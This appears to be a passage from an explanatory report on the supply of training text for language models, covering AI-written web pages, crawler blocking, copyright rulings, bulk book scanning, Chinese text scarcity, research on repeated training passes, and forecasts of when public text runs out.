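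The detector mistakes roughly 1% of human-written pages for AI writing, based on the share it flagged from 2021 and 2022, when AI wrote almost nothing on the web. If that rate has held, and if the detector misses nothing, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 was about 9%. A commercial detector from the same company agreed with it on 96% of pages, but two detectors would often agree by chance because most pages are human-written. The agreement beyond chance was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two detectors still flagged similar shares of pages overall, so the trend is more reliable than the classification of any one page.

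The 35% is less certain than the 10%. Only 10 to 15% of pages give a publication date in their code, and according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, those pages are not a random subset of the web. A separate study of newly published websites, using a different archive, also found 35%. Both figures include pages that people wrote with AI assistance.

AI writing reduces the growth of human text more than the stock, because the older pages are still there and archives made before November 2022 contain almost no AI text. If 35% of the roughly 7 billion new addresses that Common Crawl finds each year lead to AI-written pages, about 4.5 billion lead to human-written ones, and the yearly human additions fall from 9% to 6% of the archive. The best sources have changed least. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses, 5% on .org, and 1% on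 .edu and .gov, which is no more than its error rate. Whether or not AI text harms the models that train on it, developers who want to avoid it can use a detector or an old archive.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and it can forbid AI training in its terms of service. Obeying the file is voluntary, but Common Crawl and many companies say they obey it.

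*Consent in Crisis* (2024) checked 14,000 web domains for the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data. It measured how much of C4, a widely used dataset from a 2019 crawl, came from sites that had since added restrictions. By 2024, robots.txt files fully blocked AI crawlers from sites with about 5% of C4's tokens. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%, and most of these restrictions were about a year old. Terms of service limited the use of about 45% of C4's tokens.

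Blocking therefore removes a small share of all text but a much larger share of the best text. It also mainly affects future collection. If a site blocked crawlers in 2024, developers still had any copies of its older pages they had already collected, although the block may have given the site's owner a stronger legal argument against their use.

### Copyright and the price of good text

Copyright covers nearly all recent writing, including most web pages. US developers rely on fair use, an exception that permits some copying without permission. The most important ruling so far came in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the developer of Claude. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully buy books, scan them and train on the scans, because the training was transformative. He also held that the company had infringed copyright by downloading 7 million pirated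 books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"), from the Chinese business site TMTPost, recounts the case and its aftermath.

The settlement does not decide the question for anyone else, and other trial judges need not follow Alsup's ruling. In the same month as that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors' evidence was weak, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In July 2026 the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the books used to train Gemini. They argue that publishers let Google scan books only for limited purposes such as Google Books, not for training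 a commercial AI model.

Copyright disputes have so far mostly affected where developers get books and how much they pay for them. If higher courts rejected fair use for training, developers would need permission for most of the web, which would reduce the amount of usable text much more. Text that clearly comes with permission is scarce. *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of the size of FineWeb.

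Developers can also pay for permission. One publishing executive told reporters that AI companies were offering about $10 per book for a permanent training license, which he considered far too little. Educating Silicon assumes 120,000 tokens per book, which makes that price about $80 per million tokens. US federal court records contain an estimated 2.7 trillion tokens and are open to the public, but the courts charge 10 cents a page, so the whole collection would cost about $1 billion, or $370 per million tokens. Hiring people to write would cost even more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, which is more than $2,000 per million tokens.

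### Used books

Alsup's ruling made buying books the safer way to get them. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that AI companies were buying used books in bulk through ISBNdb, a company that runs a book database. According to TMTPost, single orders ranged from 1,000 to 1 million copies, and the buyers showed no preference for any subject and little interest in price. One bookseller's sales rose from about 20 books a week to hundreds. After delivery, workers cut off the spines, fed the pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. Anthropic had done the same in a secret project that began in early 2024, spending tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within a year.

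Books would add little text to a modern training set. A million books contain about 0.12 trillion tokens at 120,000 tokens each, or 0.23 trillion if they are as long as the volumes in Harvard's collection. Even 10 million books would add only 1.2 to 2.3 trillion tokens, equal to 6 to 15% of a training set of 15 to 20 trillion. Books are attractive because of their quality. Editors have checked most of them, many have never been online, and ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 are certain to contain no AI writing.

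All the world's books would contain at least 21 trillion tokens, more than the distinct text anyone has published from Common Crawl. But many of the 180 million titles are rare or exist only in libraries, and a company can't borrow library books if its scanning process destroys them.

### Private messages

There is a huge amount of private text, but its quality is doubtful. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers can use much of what people write on closed platforms and in messaging apps. Training on it would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. A model might also reveal personal information to strangers. Social media posts are also probably much worse for training than web pages.

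No single developer has access to all of it either. Educating Silicon puts the email stored in Google's Gmail at about 400 trillion tokens and Facebook posts at 140 trillion. Google and Meta could each multiply their own supply, but neither could use the other's, and most AI companies have no such store. According to the same post, Meta reportedly used no user data for Llama 3, its 2024 model, even though Mark Zuckerberg had boasted that its collection was larger than Common Crawl. An estimate of the usable stock that includes private messages therefore combines text available to every developer with text that only one or two companies might use.

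### The shortage of Chinese text

Text can be scarce in one language even when the world total looks ample. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that almost a fifth of internet users are Chinese, but only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, compared with nearly half in English, 6% in Spanish and 5% in Japanese. The 1.3% seems to be a share of websites, not words. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) gives the same figure as a share of websites, down from 4.3% in 2013.

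If Chinese sites also contained 1.3% of the text on the indexed web, they would have about 6.6 trillion raw tokens. If 10 to 40% of those were usable, that would leave 0.7 to 2.7 trillion. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which its developers could get only by using other languages too, mainly English. A model can learn much of what it needs from English text, but that text is a poor source on Chinese law, local affairs or how people write in Chinese.

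Chinese people write far more than these figures suggest, but much of it is on closed platforms. Educating Silicon estimates that Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, has 38 trillion tokens of posts, several times the estimate for all Chinese websites. The messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, according to Stan. These restrictions reduce the quantity of available text as well as its quality. Some of the best public text is also becoming scarcer. China's supreme court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, according to HotAir.

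To try to fill the gap, China's National Data Administration announced a plan in June 2026 to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance. A year earlier, TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) reported an official's count of more than 35,000 high-quality datasets, totaling over 400 petabytes. At 4 bytes per token, 400 petabytes of text would be 100,000 trillion tokens, about 200 times the estimate for the entire indexed web. Nearly all of the data must therefore be images, video, measurements or other non-text data, so the total is almost no help in estimating how much Chinese text is available.

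## How much is gained by training on the same text repeatedly

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. The first few repeats help almost as much as new text, but later ones add less, and too many make the model worse. How soon that happens depends mainly on the model's size relative to the dataset and on how the developer trains it.

### Why repeats lose value

When a model first trains on a passage, it learns some things that apply to other texts, such as grammar or a widely known fact, and some that apply only to that passage. On the second pass, it already predicts much of the passage correctly, so it has less error to correct. With each repetition, more of the remaining error comes from details that appear nowhere else, and learning those is memorization. The model is overfitting when memorization starts to worsen its predictions of new text.

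Researchers detect overfitting by measuring the loss on text kept out of training. The loss on the training text keeps falling with each pass, while the loss on the held-out text levels off and eventually rises. The held-out loss starts rising sooner for larger models trained on the same text because they can memorize more of it.

### The 2023 formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives, to a close approximation,

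D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would help as much as all the passes combined. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its fitted value was 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. D′ can never exceed 16.39 times U, however many times the text is repeated.

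For 100 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these values, in trillions of tokens:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 373 | 91% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 64% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 | 36% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 | Approaches zero |

The 16th pass adds the equivalent of 39 trillion new tokens and the 40th adds 8 trillion, though each takes as much computation as the first.

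The formula comes from a study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters on text from C4. In some experiments, they kept the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes. In others, they kept the amount of computation fixed and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

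Test scores followed a similar pattern. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 20.9 over 19 tasks after one pass over 55 billion tokens. The average was 20.6 when the same total came from four passes over a smaller dataset, 19.2 with 14 passes, and 14.1 with 44.

The main flaw is in how the team fitted the formula. They used 182 runs and left out most of those in which extra passes or parameters had raised the loss, reasoning that a developer would stop training sooner. The formula can therefore show further repetition becoming useless but never harmful, and it underestimated the loss of the models trained for 44 passes.

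### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues replaced the declining value of repeats with a separate penalty. Their simplest formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are from Hoffmann and colleagues, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P measures how strongly a given way of training overfits. The formula was fitted to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. A more flexible version, in which doubling the repeats more than doubles the penalty, fitted the results better. Even the simple version fitted the 2023 study's runs better than that study's own formula did.

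The two formulas divide computation differently between model size and passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes. Under the more flexible penalty formula, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The larger model scored 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3.

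They traced the disagreement to the coefficients for model size and data, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to results from Hoffmann's team rather than to their own. The borrowed coefficients explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-pass runs, while refitted ones explained 99%. With the refitted coefficients, the 2023 results also favor larger models and fewer passes. The value of 15.39 depends on the borrowed coefficients too, so its two decimal places overstate its precision.

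Developers can reduce overfitting by changing how they train, which is called regularization. The most common method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many passages keep pushing it in the same direction, which favors general patterns over the details of one passage. Most developers set the strength of weight decay to about 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, so developers could repeat the text about 3.3 times as often for the same penalty.

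Strong weight decay raised the loss of models that saw only fresh text. But with 250 million unique tokens, it began to help at about 3.2e18 FLOP, roughly 170 times the compute-optimal amount for that much text. With 500 million tokens and 3e19 FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 16.6.

### What one repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. At each model size, they trained models for a single pass on different amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each run with repeats. For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 fresh ones. Their main set of models had 23 to 361 million parameters and made up to 16 passes.

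A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Under the 2023 formula, it takes about 25. By the newer measurements, five passes over 100 trillion tokens would be worth about 300 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 450 trillion under the 2023 formula. This threefold multiplier is at the low end of the three- to fivefold range used in forecasts of the data stock.

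These experiments also show that the best number of passes falls with model size only if the dataset does not grow with the model. When every model trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. Over four passes, the average value of a repeated token fell from 0.81 in a model with 59 million parameters to 0.59 in one with 1 billion. But when Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

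The kind of text matters too. After 16 passes, a small model's loss on computer code had risen well above its lowest point, while its loss on books had not risen. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model learns what it can from it in fewer passes. The order of the repeats can matter even more. Training on each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens), compared with going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it.

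Some datasets already contain many repeats. FineWeb contains so many copies that a model trains on the average passage four or five times in a single pass. Multiplying FineWeb's published size to allow for repetition therefore counts part of the gain twice.

### When only one source is scarce

Developers rarely repeat everything equally. They may have plenty of ordinary web text but little text in a particular language or on a particular subject. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a small amount of German text with English text that never ran out, and measured the loss on new German text.

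The best results came from repeating the German text up to 15 to 20 times, far more than the four passes that developers often treat as a limit. The constant supply of new English text apparently slowed overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner, but still reached a lower loss before they did.

This helps a developer who wants to get more out of a few good sources, such as textbooks or an encyclopedia. It does much less to extend the total supply, because it works only while there is plenty of other text. Chai and Xiong also found that when the repeated and fresh text came from the same source, replacing some of the fresh text with repeats was never better than using only fresh text.

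Sedova and colleagues also tested whether repeating the best text works better than adding slightly worse text. They compared training on the top 1% of a web collection (26 million tokens) with training on the top 10%. The model trained on the larger selection had a lower final loss, 2.33 compared with 2.80. This supports the earlier finding that filters should become less strict as training runs grow. Developers can also have a model rewrite good text instead of repeating it word for word.

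### Spending computation to save text

A developer with plenty of computation but little text can use more computation to learn more from each passage. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tests how far this can go with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary weight decay, the lowest loss was 3.75, and adding more passes or parameters eventually raised the loss. The researchers then tuned the weight decay for each model size, using values up to 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength. The loss then kept falling as model size increased, up to their largest model, at 1.4 billion parameters.

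They reduced the loss further by ensembling, which means training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The models seem to learn somewhat different patterns from the text. Together, two models with 300 million parameters each did better than one with 600 million.

The researchers measured these gains by how much more text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. Their best single model matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much. The study's more widely quoted figures, 2.29 and 5.17, are extrapolations to infinitely large models and ensembles. The extrapolated gains were about the same for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

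An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every model in it must process each request. To avoid this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model of the same size.

Training compute is a larger obstacle. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the study's rule of thumb implies, training all five took about 1.3e20 FLOP, or about 11,000 times the compute-optimal budget for 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would need 7.6e29 FLOP, nearly four times the largest run that Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. The best single model took about a tenth as much compute as the five together, so its smaller gain would be feasible.

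The study's most striking result, a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But processing less text per training step was enough to raise the average for a single model trained on the small dataset from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get that improvement, so the comparison probably overstates the reduction.

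### Diffusion models

Ordinary language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change with each pass through the data, so the same passage gives the model a new task each time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive ones on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes. The diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving. Fitting the 2023 formula to these results gave an R* of about 494 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. The value for ordinary models is twice the original 15.39, so the constant can vary widely between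 studies of the same kind of model.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. In a larger test, they trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests. They also found that test scores can keep improving after the loss on held-out text starts to rise, so further passes can still help at that point.

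Later work suggests that most of this advantage came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that had too little protection against overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both comparisons used the standard weight decay of 0.1. At that setting, with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, its diffusion model also had a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss, so this result is best read as a tie.

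Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 0.6 billion parameters that made 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six tests and the ordinary model 46.8%. Hiding random input tokens from an ordinary model during training raised its average to 48.0%, which closed nearly all of the gap. Stronger weight decay raised it to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model at each training step, gave the best result, 51.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from dropout, but they applied it to a different part of the model, where Gao and colleagues also saw little improvement in test scores.

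Hiding tokens still seems to help a little when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both intact and partly hidden text, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Their tests used up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens. The largest improvement in a test score was from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is still only 5 points above random guessing.

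Diffusion models also need much more computation to catch up with ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount at which diffusion models overtake them. For 15 trillion unique tokens, it gives about 8e30 FLOP, some 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2030. This extrapolates from datasets of at most 100 million tokens, but it gives little reason to expect diffusion to relieve a shortage of text this decade. Multiplying diffusion's threefold saving by the gains from strong weight decay would also overstate the combined benefit, since both come largely from preventing the same overfitting.

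### From small models to the largest

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 2 billion parameters and at most a few billion unique tokens. The formulas fitted to them give opposite predictions for very large runs. The 2e29 FLOP run in the earlier example would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. If only 100 trillion of those tokens were unique, the model would make about eight passes over them. The 2023 formula predicts that this would be as useful as training on about 675 trillion fresh tokens, most of what the run needed.

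Chai and Xiong fitted a penalty that, like the simple one from Lovelace and colleagues, depends only on the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For this run, the penalty is about 0.065 bits per byte, or roughly 0.2 in the units of loss used for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's limited size and data together added only 0.156 to its loss, so the run would be worse than a single pass. This happens because the penalty stays the same when the model and the dataset grow together, while the benefit of additional text shrinks.

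Evidence from larger models suggests that this is too pessimistic. Galactica, a scientific model that Meta released in 2022, had 120 billion parameters and made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. It had more than one parameter per unique token, a worse ratio than in the example. By Chai and Xiong's formula, repetition should have done more harm than good. Yet its loss on held-out text fell throughout the first four passes, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. The loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth, and the developers stopped training. The formula also predicts that four passes would raise the loss of the 2023 study's 8.7-billion-parameter model by about 1.6% compared with fresh text, about three times the 0.5% that the study measured. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which may explain much of the discrepancy.

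These two cases support training for about four passes, though Galactica is weaker evidence because it had no counterpart trained on fresh text. Four passes are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text by the 2023 formula, or 2.8 to 3.4 times as much by Chai and Xiong's measurements with 1 billion tokens. Strong weight decay might allow more passes, but the evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters. A developer could also reduce the risk by training a smaller model. With 4 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion, the example run would have about a tenth of the predicted penalty but would also use only a tenth of the computation.

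## When training runs would need all the usable text

Forecasters predict when text will run short by comparing the effective stock with the size of the datasets that developers are likely to use. In the best-known forecast, published in June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that a single training run would use all public human text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. The largest disclosed datasets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed.

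### From the raw stock to the effective stock

The forecast starts with the 510 trillion raw tokens on the indexed web and adjusts them twice:

effective stock = raw stock × usable share × gain from repetition

The usable share is 10 to 40%, so filtering divides the stock by between 2.5 and 10. Repetition then multiplies what remains by 3 to 5. For numbers that are multiplied together, the natural midpoints of these ranges are 20% and 3.9, which give

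510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion

The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving about three quarters of the raw stock. Villalobos and colleagues round the result to "on the order of 300 trillion tokens", with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the raw stock is held at 510 trillion, the most pessimistic adjustments give about 150 trillion and the most optimistic about 1,000 trillion.

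The range for repetition is partly a judgment about what developers will do. Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from the 2023 repetition study, but cut the top of the range to 5 because a gain of 15 would take a very large number of passes and developers typically make one to four. Chai and Xiong more recently measured a gain of about 3 times from five passes, which would lower the 400 trillion to about 300 trillion.

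If the errors are independent, about two thirds of the variance in the estimated effective stock (on a logarithmic scale) comes from uncertainty about the number of pages in Google's index, about a fifth from the usable share, and only 3% from repetition.

The effective stock is smaller for a developer who relies on Common Crawl. After the same adjustments, Common Crawl's 130 trillion raw tokens become about 100 trillion, which is the bottom of the published interval. The estimate based on Nemotron-CC's methods is lower, at roughly 10 trillion usable tokens in all languages, or 30 to 40 trillion after repetition. Some developers have already trained on that many tokens, so they must be using weaker filters, other sources or text from their own crawlers.

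### Two projections of demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future datasets in two ways. The first extends the past trend, which they estimated by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval about 1.9 to 3.0), and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had not disclosed their dataset sizes. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, compute estimates of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5e25 for Gemini Ultra imply about 8 trillion and 13 trillion tokens, respectively.

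The second projection starts with the computation available for the largest training run and calculates how much data that run would need:

D = √(20C/6)

This is the earlier formula, C = 0.3 D², solved for D. The figures for C come from a 2022 study that projected training computation from its growth between 2010 and 2022, subject to limits on spending. The two projections agree until about 2030. After that, the second grows more slowly because electricity, chip production and money limit computation.

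The forecast averages the probability distributions of the two projections, giving each equal weight. Villalobos and colleagues combined them because the past trend is simpler but seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about computing power.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same dates. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, would reach 400 trillion early in 2028. It would reach 100 trillion in 2026 and 1,000 trillion in 2029, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by less than three years. The dates range from 2026, with the smallest stock and fastest growth, to 2031, with the largest stock and slowest growth.

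Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding text from closed platforms and private messages could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

At the median date, the largest training run would take about 5e28 FLOP, roughly 2,500 times as much as GPT-4. Developers could still improve models after that without new text by adding parameters while training on the same data, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They estimate that undertraining could match the gains from up to 100 times more computation with unlimited data, after which the gains level off. With computation growing fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. By this reasoning, a shortage that began in 2028 would not stop progress from larger pretraining runs until the early 2030s.

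### How overtraining changes the date

All these dates assume compute-optimal training. A developer who overtrains by a factor of five uses five times as many tokens per parameter, but the model is smaller, so the same amount of compute uses only √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. That is roughly one year of growth in training data, so the forecast moves from 2028 to 2027. The run that used up the stock would then take about 6e27 FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 uses ten times as much data and moves the date to 2025.

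Such heavy overtraining can be profitable if people use the model enough. Using a simple model of a developer's revenues and costs, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by up to 100 times might make sense, depending on how much demand rises when a model gets better. Meta had already come close with the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained about tenfold.

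### How the forecast has changed since 2022

In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the same group predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text much sooner. The group wrote "likely before 2026" in the abstract, but its 2024 announcement gives the predicted year as 2024. In 2022 it estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

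The 2022 forecast was about right on demand. Developers reached 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Llama 3 passed that with 15 trillion. But the supply estimate was too low, and Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons in the announcement. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to be at least as good as curated text, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Researchers had also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the effective stock by a further factor of 2 to 5. Multiplying the original 10 trillion by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion. The new estimate is somewhat higher, at 300 trillion, so rounding or smaller changes must account for the difference.

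Over two years, these revisions moved the median date by four years. Both reasons for the change were discoveries about how to use existing text, not large new sources of it. More such discoveries could move the date again, but the estimate already includes the largest gains from repetition.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". It still estimated the stock of public text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and found that training datasets were growing slightly faster than before, by 2.7 times a year. On that trend, a single run could use all the public text before 2030, and sooner with overtraining. But Epoch AI now thought other data could make up the difference. It calculated that images, audio and video might increase the public stock tenfold or more if they proved as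 useful as text, and that synthetic data might also be enough to continue scaling.

| Forecast | Text counted | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens | When one run would use it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text | About 10 | 2024, or "likely before 2026" |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Usable public text, with repetition | 300 (100 to 1,000) | 2028 (2026 to 2032) |
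| Epoch AI, 2025 | Public text | 100 to 1,000 | Possibly before 2030 |

Some of the past growth in datasets made up for earlier models having too little data, which is a one-time gain. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, a fiftyfold increase in four years, or about 2.7 times a year. But GPT-3 had far too little data for its size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a smaller model on about 1 trillion tokens. From that starting point, the growth is only about twofold a year, which is what fourfold annual growth in computation requires. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 would reach 400 trillion in 2029 instead of 2028.

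Epoch AI gives another reason to expect slower growth. Developers are spending more of their computation on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which uses much less human text than pretraining.

### Dataset sizes in 2025 and 2026

The leading American companies rarely disclose how much data they use, so most of the evidence comes from developers who release their models for anyone to download. Most of the large downloadable models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. The parameters in those parts are called active, and only they count as N in the formula C = 6ND.

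| Model (developer) | Release | Training tokens, in trillions | Active parameters, in billions | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 14.8 | 37 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 | 17 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3, largest version (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 17 | 13 | 1,300 |
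| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 45 | 41 | 1,100 |

The forecast is that datasets grow 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024, reaching about 30 trillion by April 2025 and about 90 trillion by July 2026. Llama 4 Scout was ahead of the forecast in April 2025, but Inkling's 45 trillion tokens are half the July 2026 figure. They also include images, audio and video, so Inkling's text alone is further behind. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to Inkling, the largest disclosed datasets grew by about 1.6 times a year, below the forecast's range of 1.9 to 3.0.

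If that slower growth continued from 45 trillion tokens, the dates would move back by two to four years:

| Effective stock | 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion in January 2024 | 1.6 times a year from 45 trillion in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2026 | 2028 |
| 400 trillion | 2028 | 2031 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2029 | 2033 |

The right-hand column relies on two data points and leaves out the companies with the most computing power. Thinking Machines says its model Inkling is not the strongest available, and companies with stronger models may well have used more data.

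Inkling's figures also show how far computation and data can move apart. Its training took

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1e25 FLOP

That is about half the estimate for GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. Under the rule of 20, this much computation would train a model with 300 billion parameters on only about 6 trillion tokens. Inkling used more than seven times as much data and far fewer active parameters.

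But the rule of 20 comes from conventional models, and a mixture of experts probably needs more tokens per active parameter. No one has settled how many. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that about 60, half his earlier assumption, is best for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. Inkling uses a 24th of its 975 billion parameters at a time, so its best ratio may be higher. Even if that ratio were several times Nesov's guess, Inkling would still be overtrained.

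### What the Claude models imply about demand

The forecast's second projection depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow. If their computation had quadrupled every year since GPT-4 in 2023, they would have reached about 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so pretraining used even less.

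The 18 trillion tokens that the rule of 20 gives for such a run are only slightly more than Llama 3 used in 2024. But the number depends heavily on how the developer trains:

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed for 1e26 FLOP, in trillions |
|---|---|
| 20 (the conventional rule) | 18 |
| 60 (Nesov's guess for a mixture of experts) | 32 |
| 1,100 (Inkling's ratio) | 135 |

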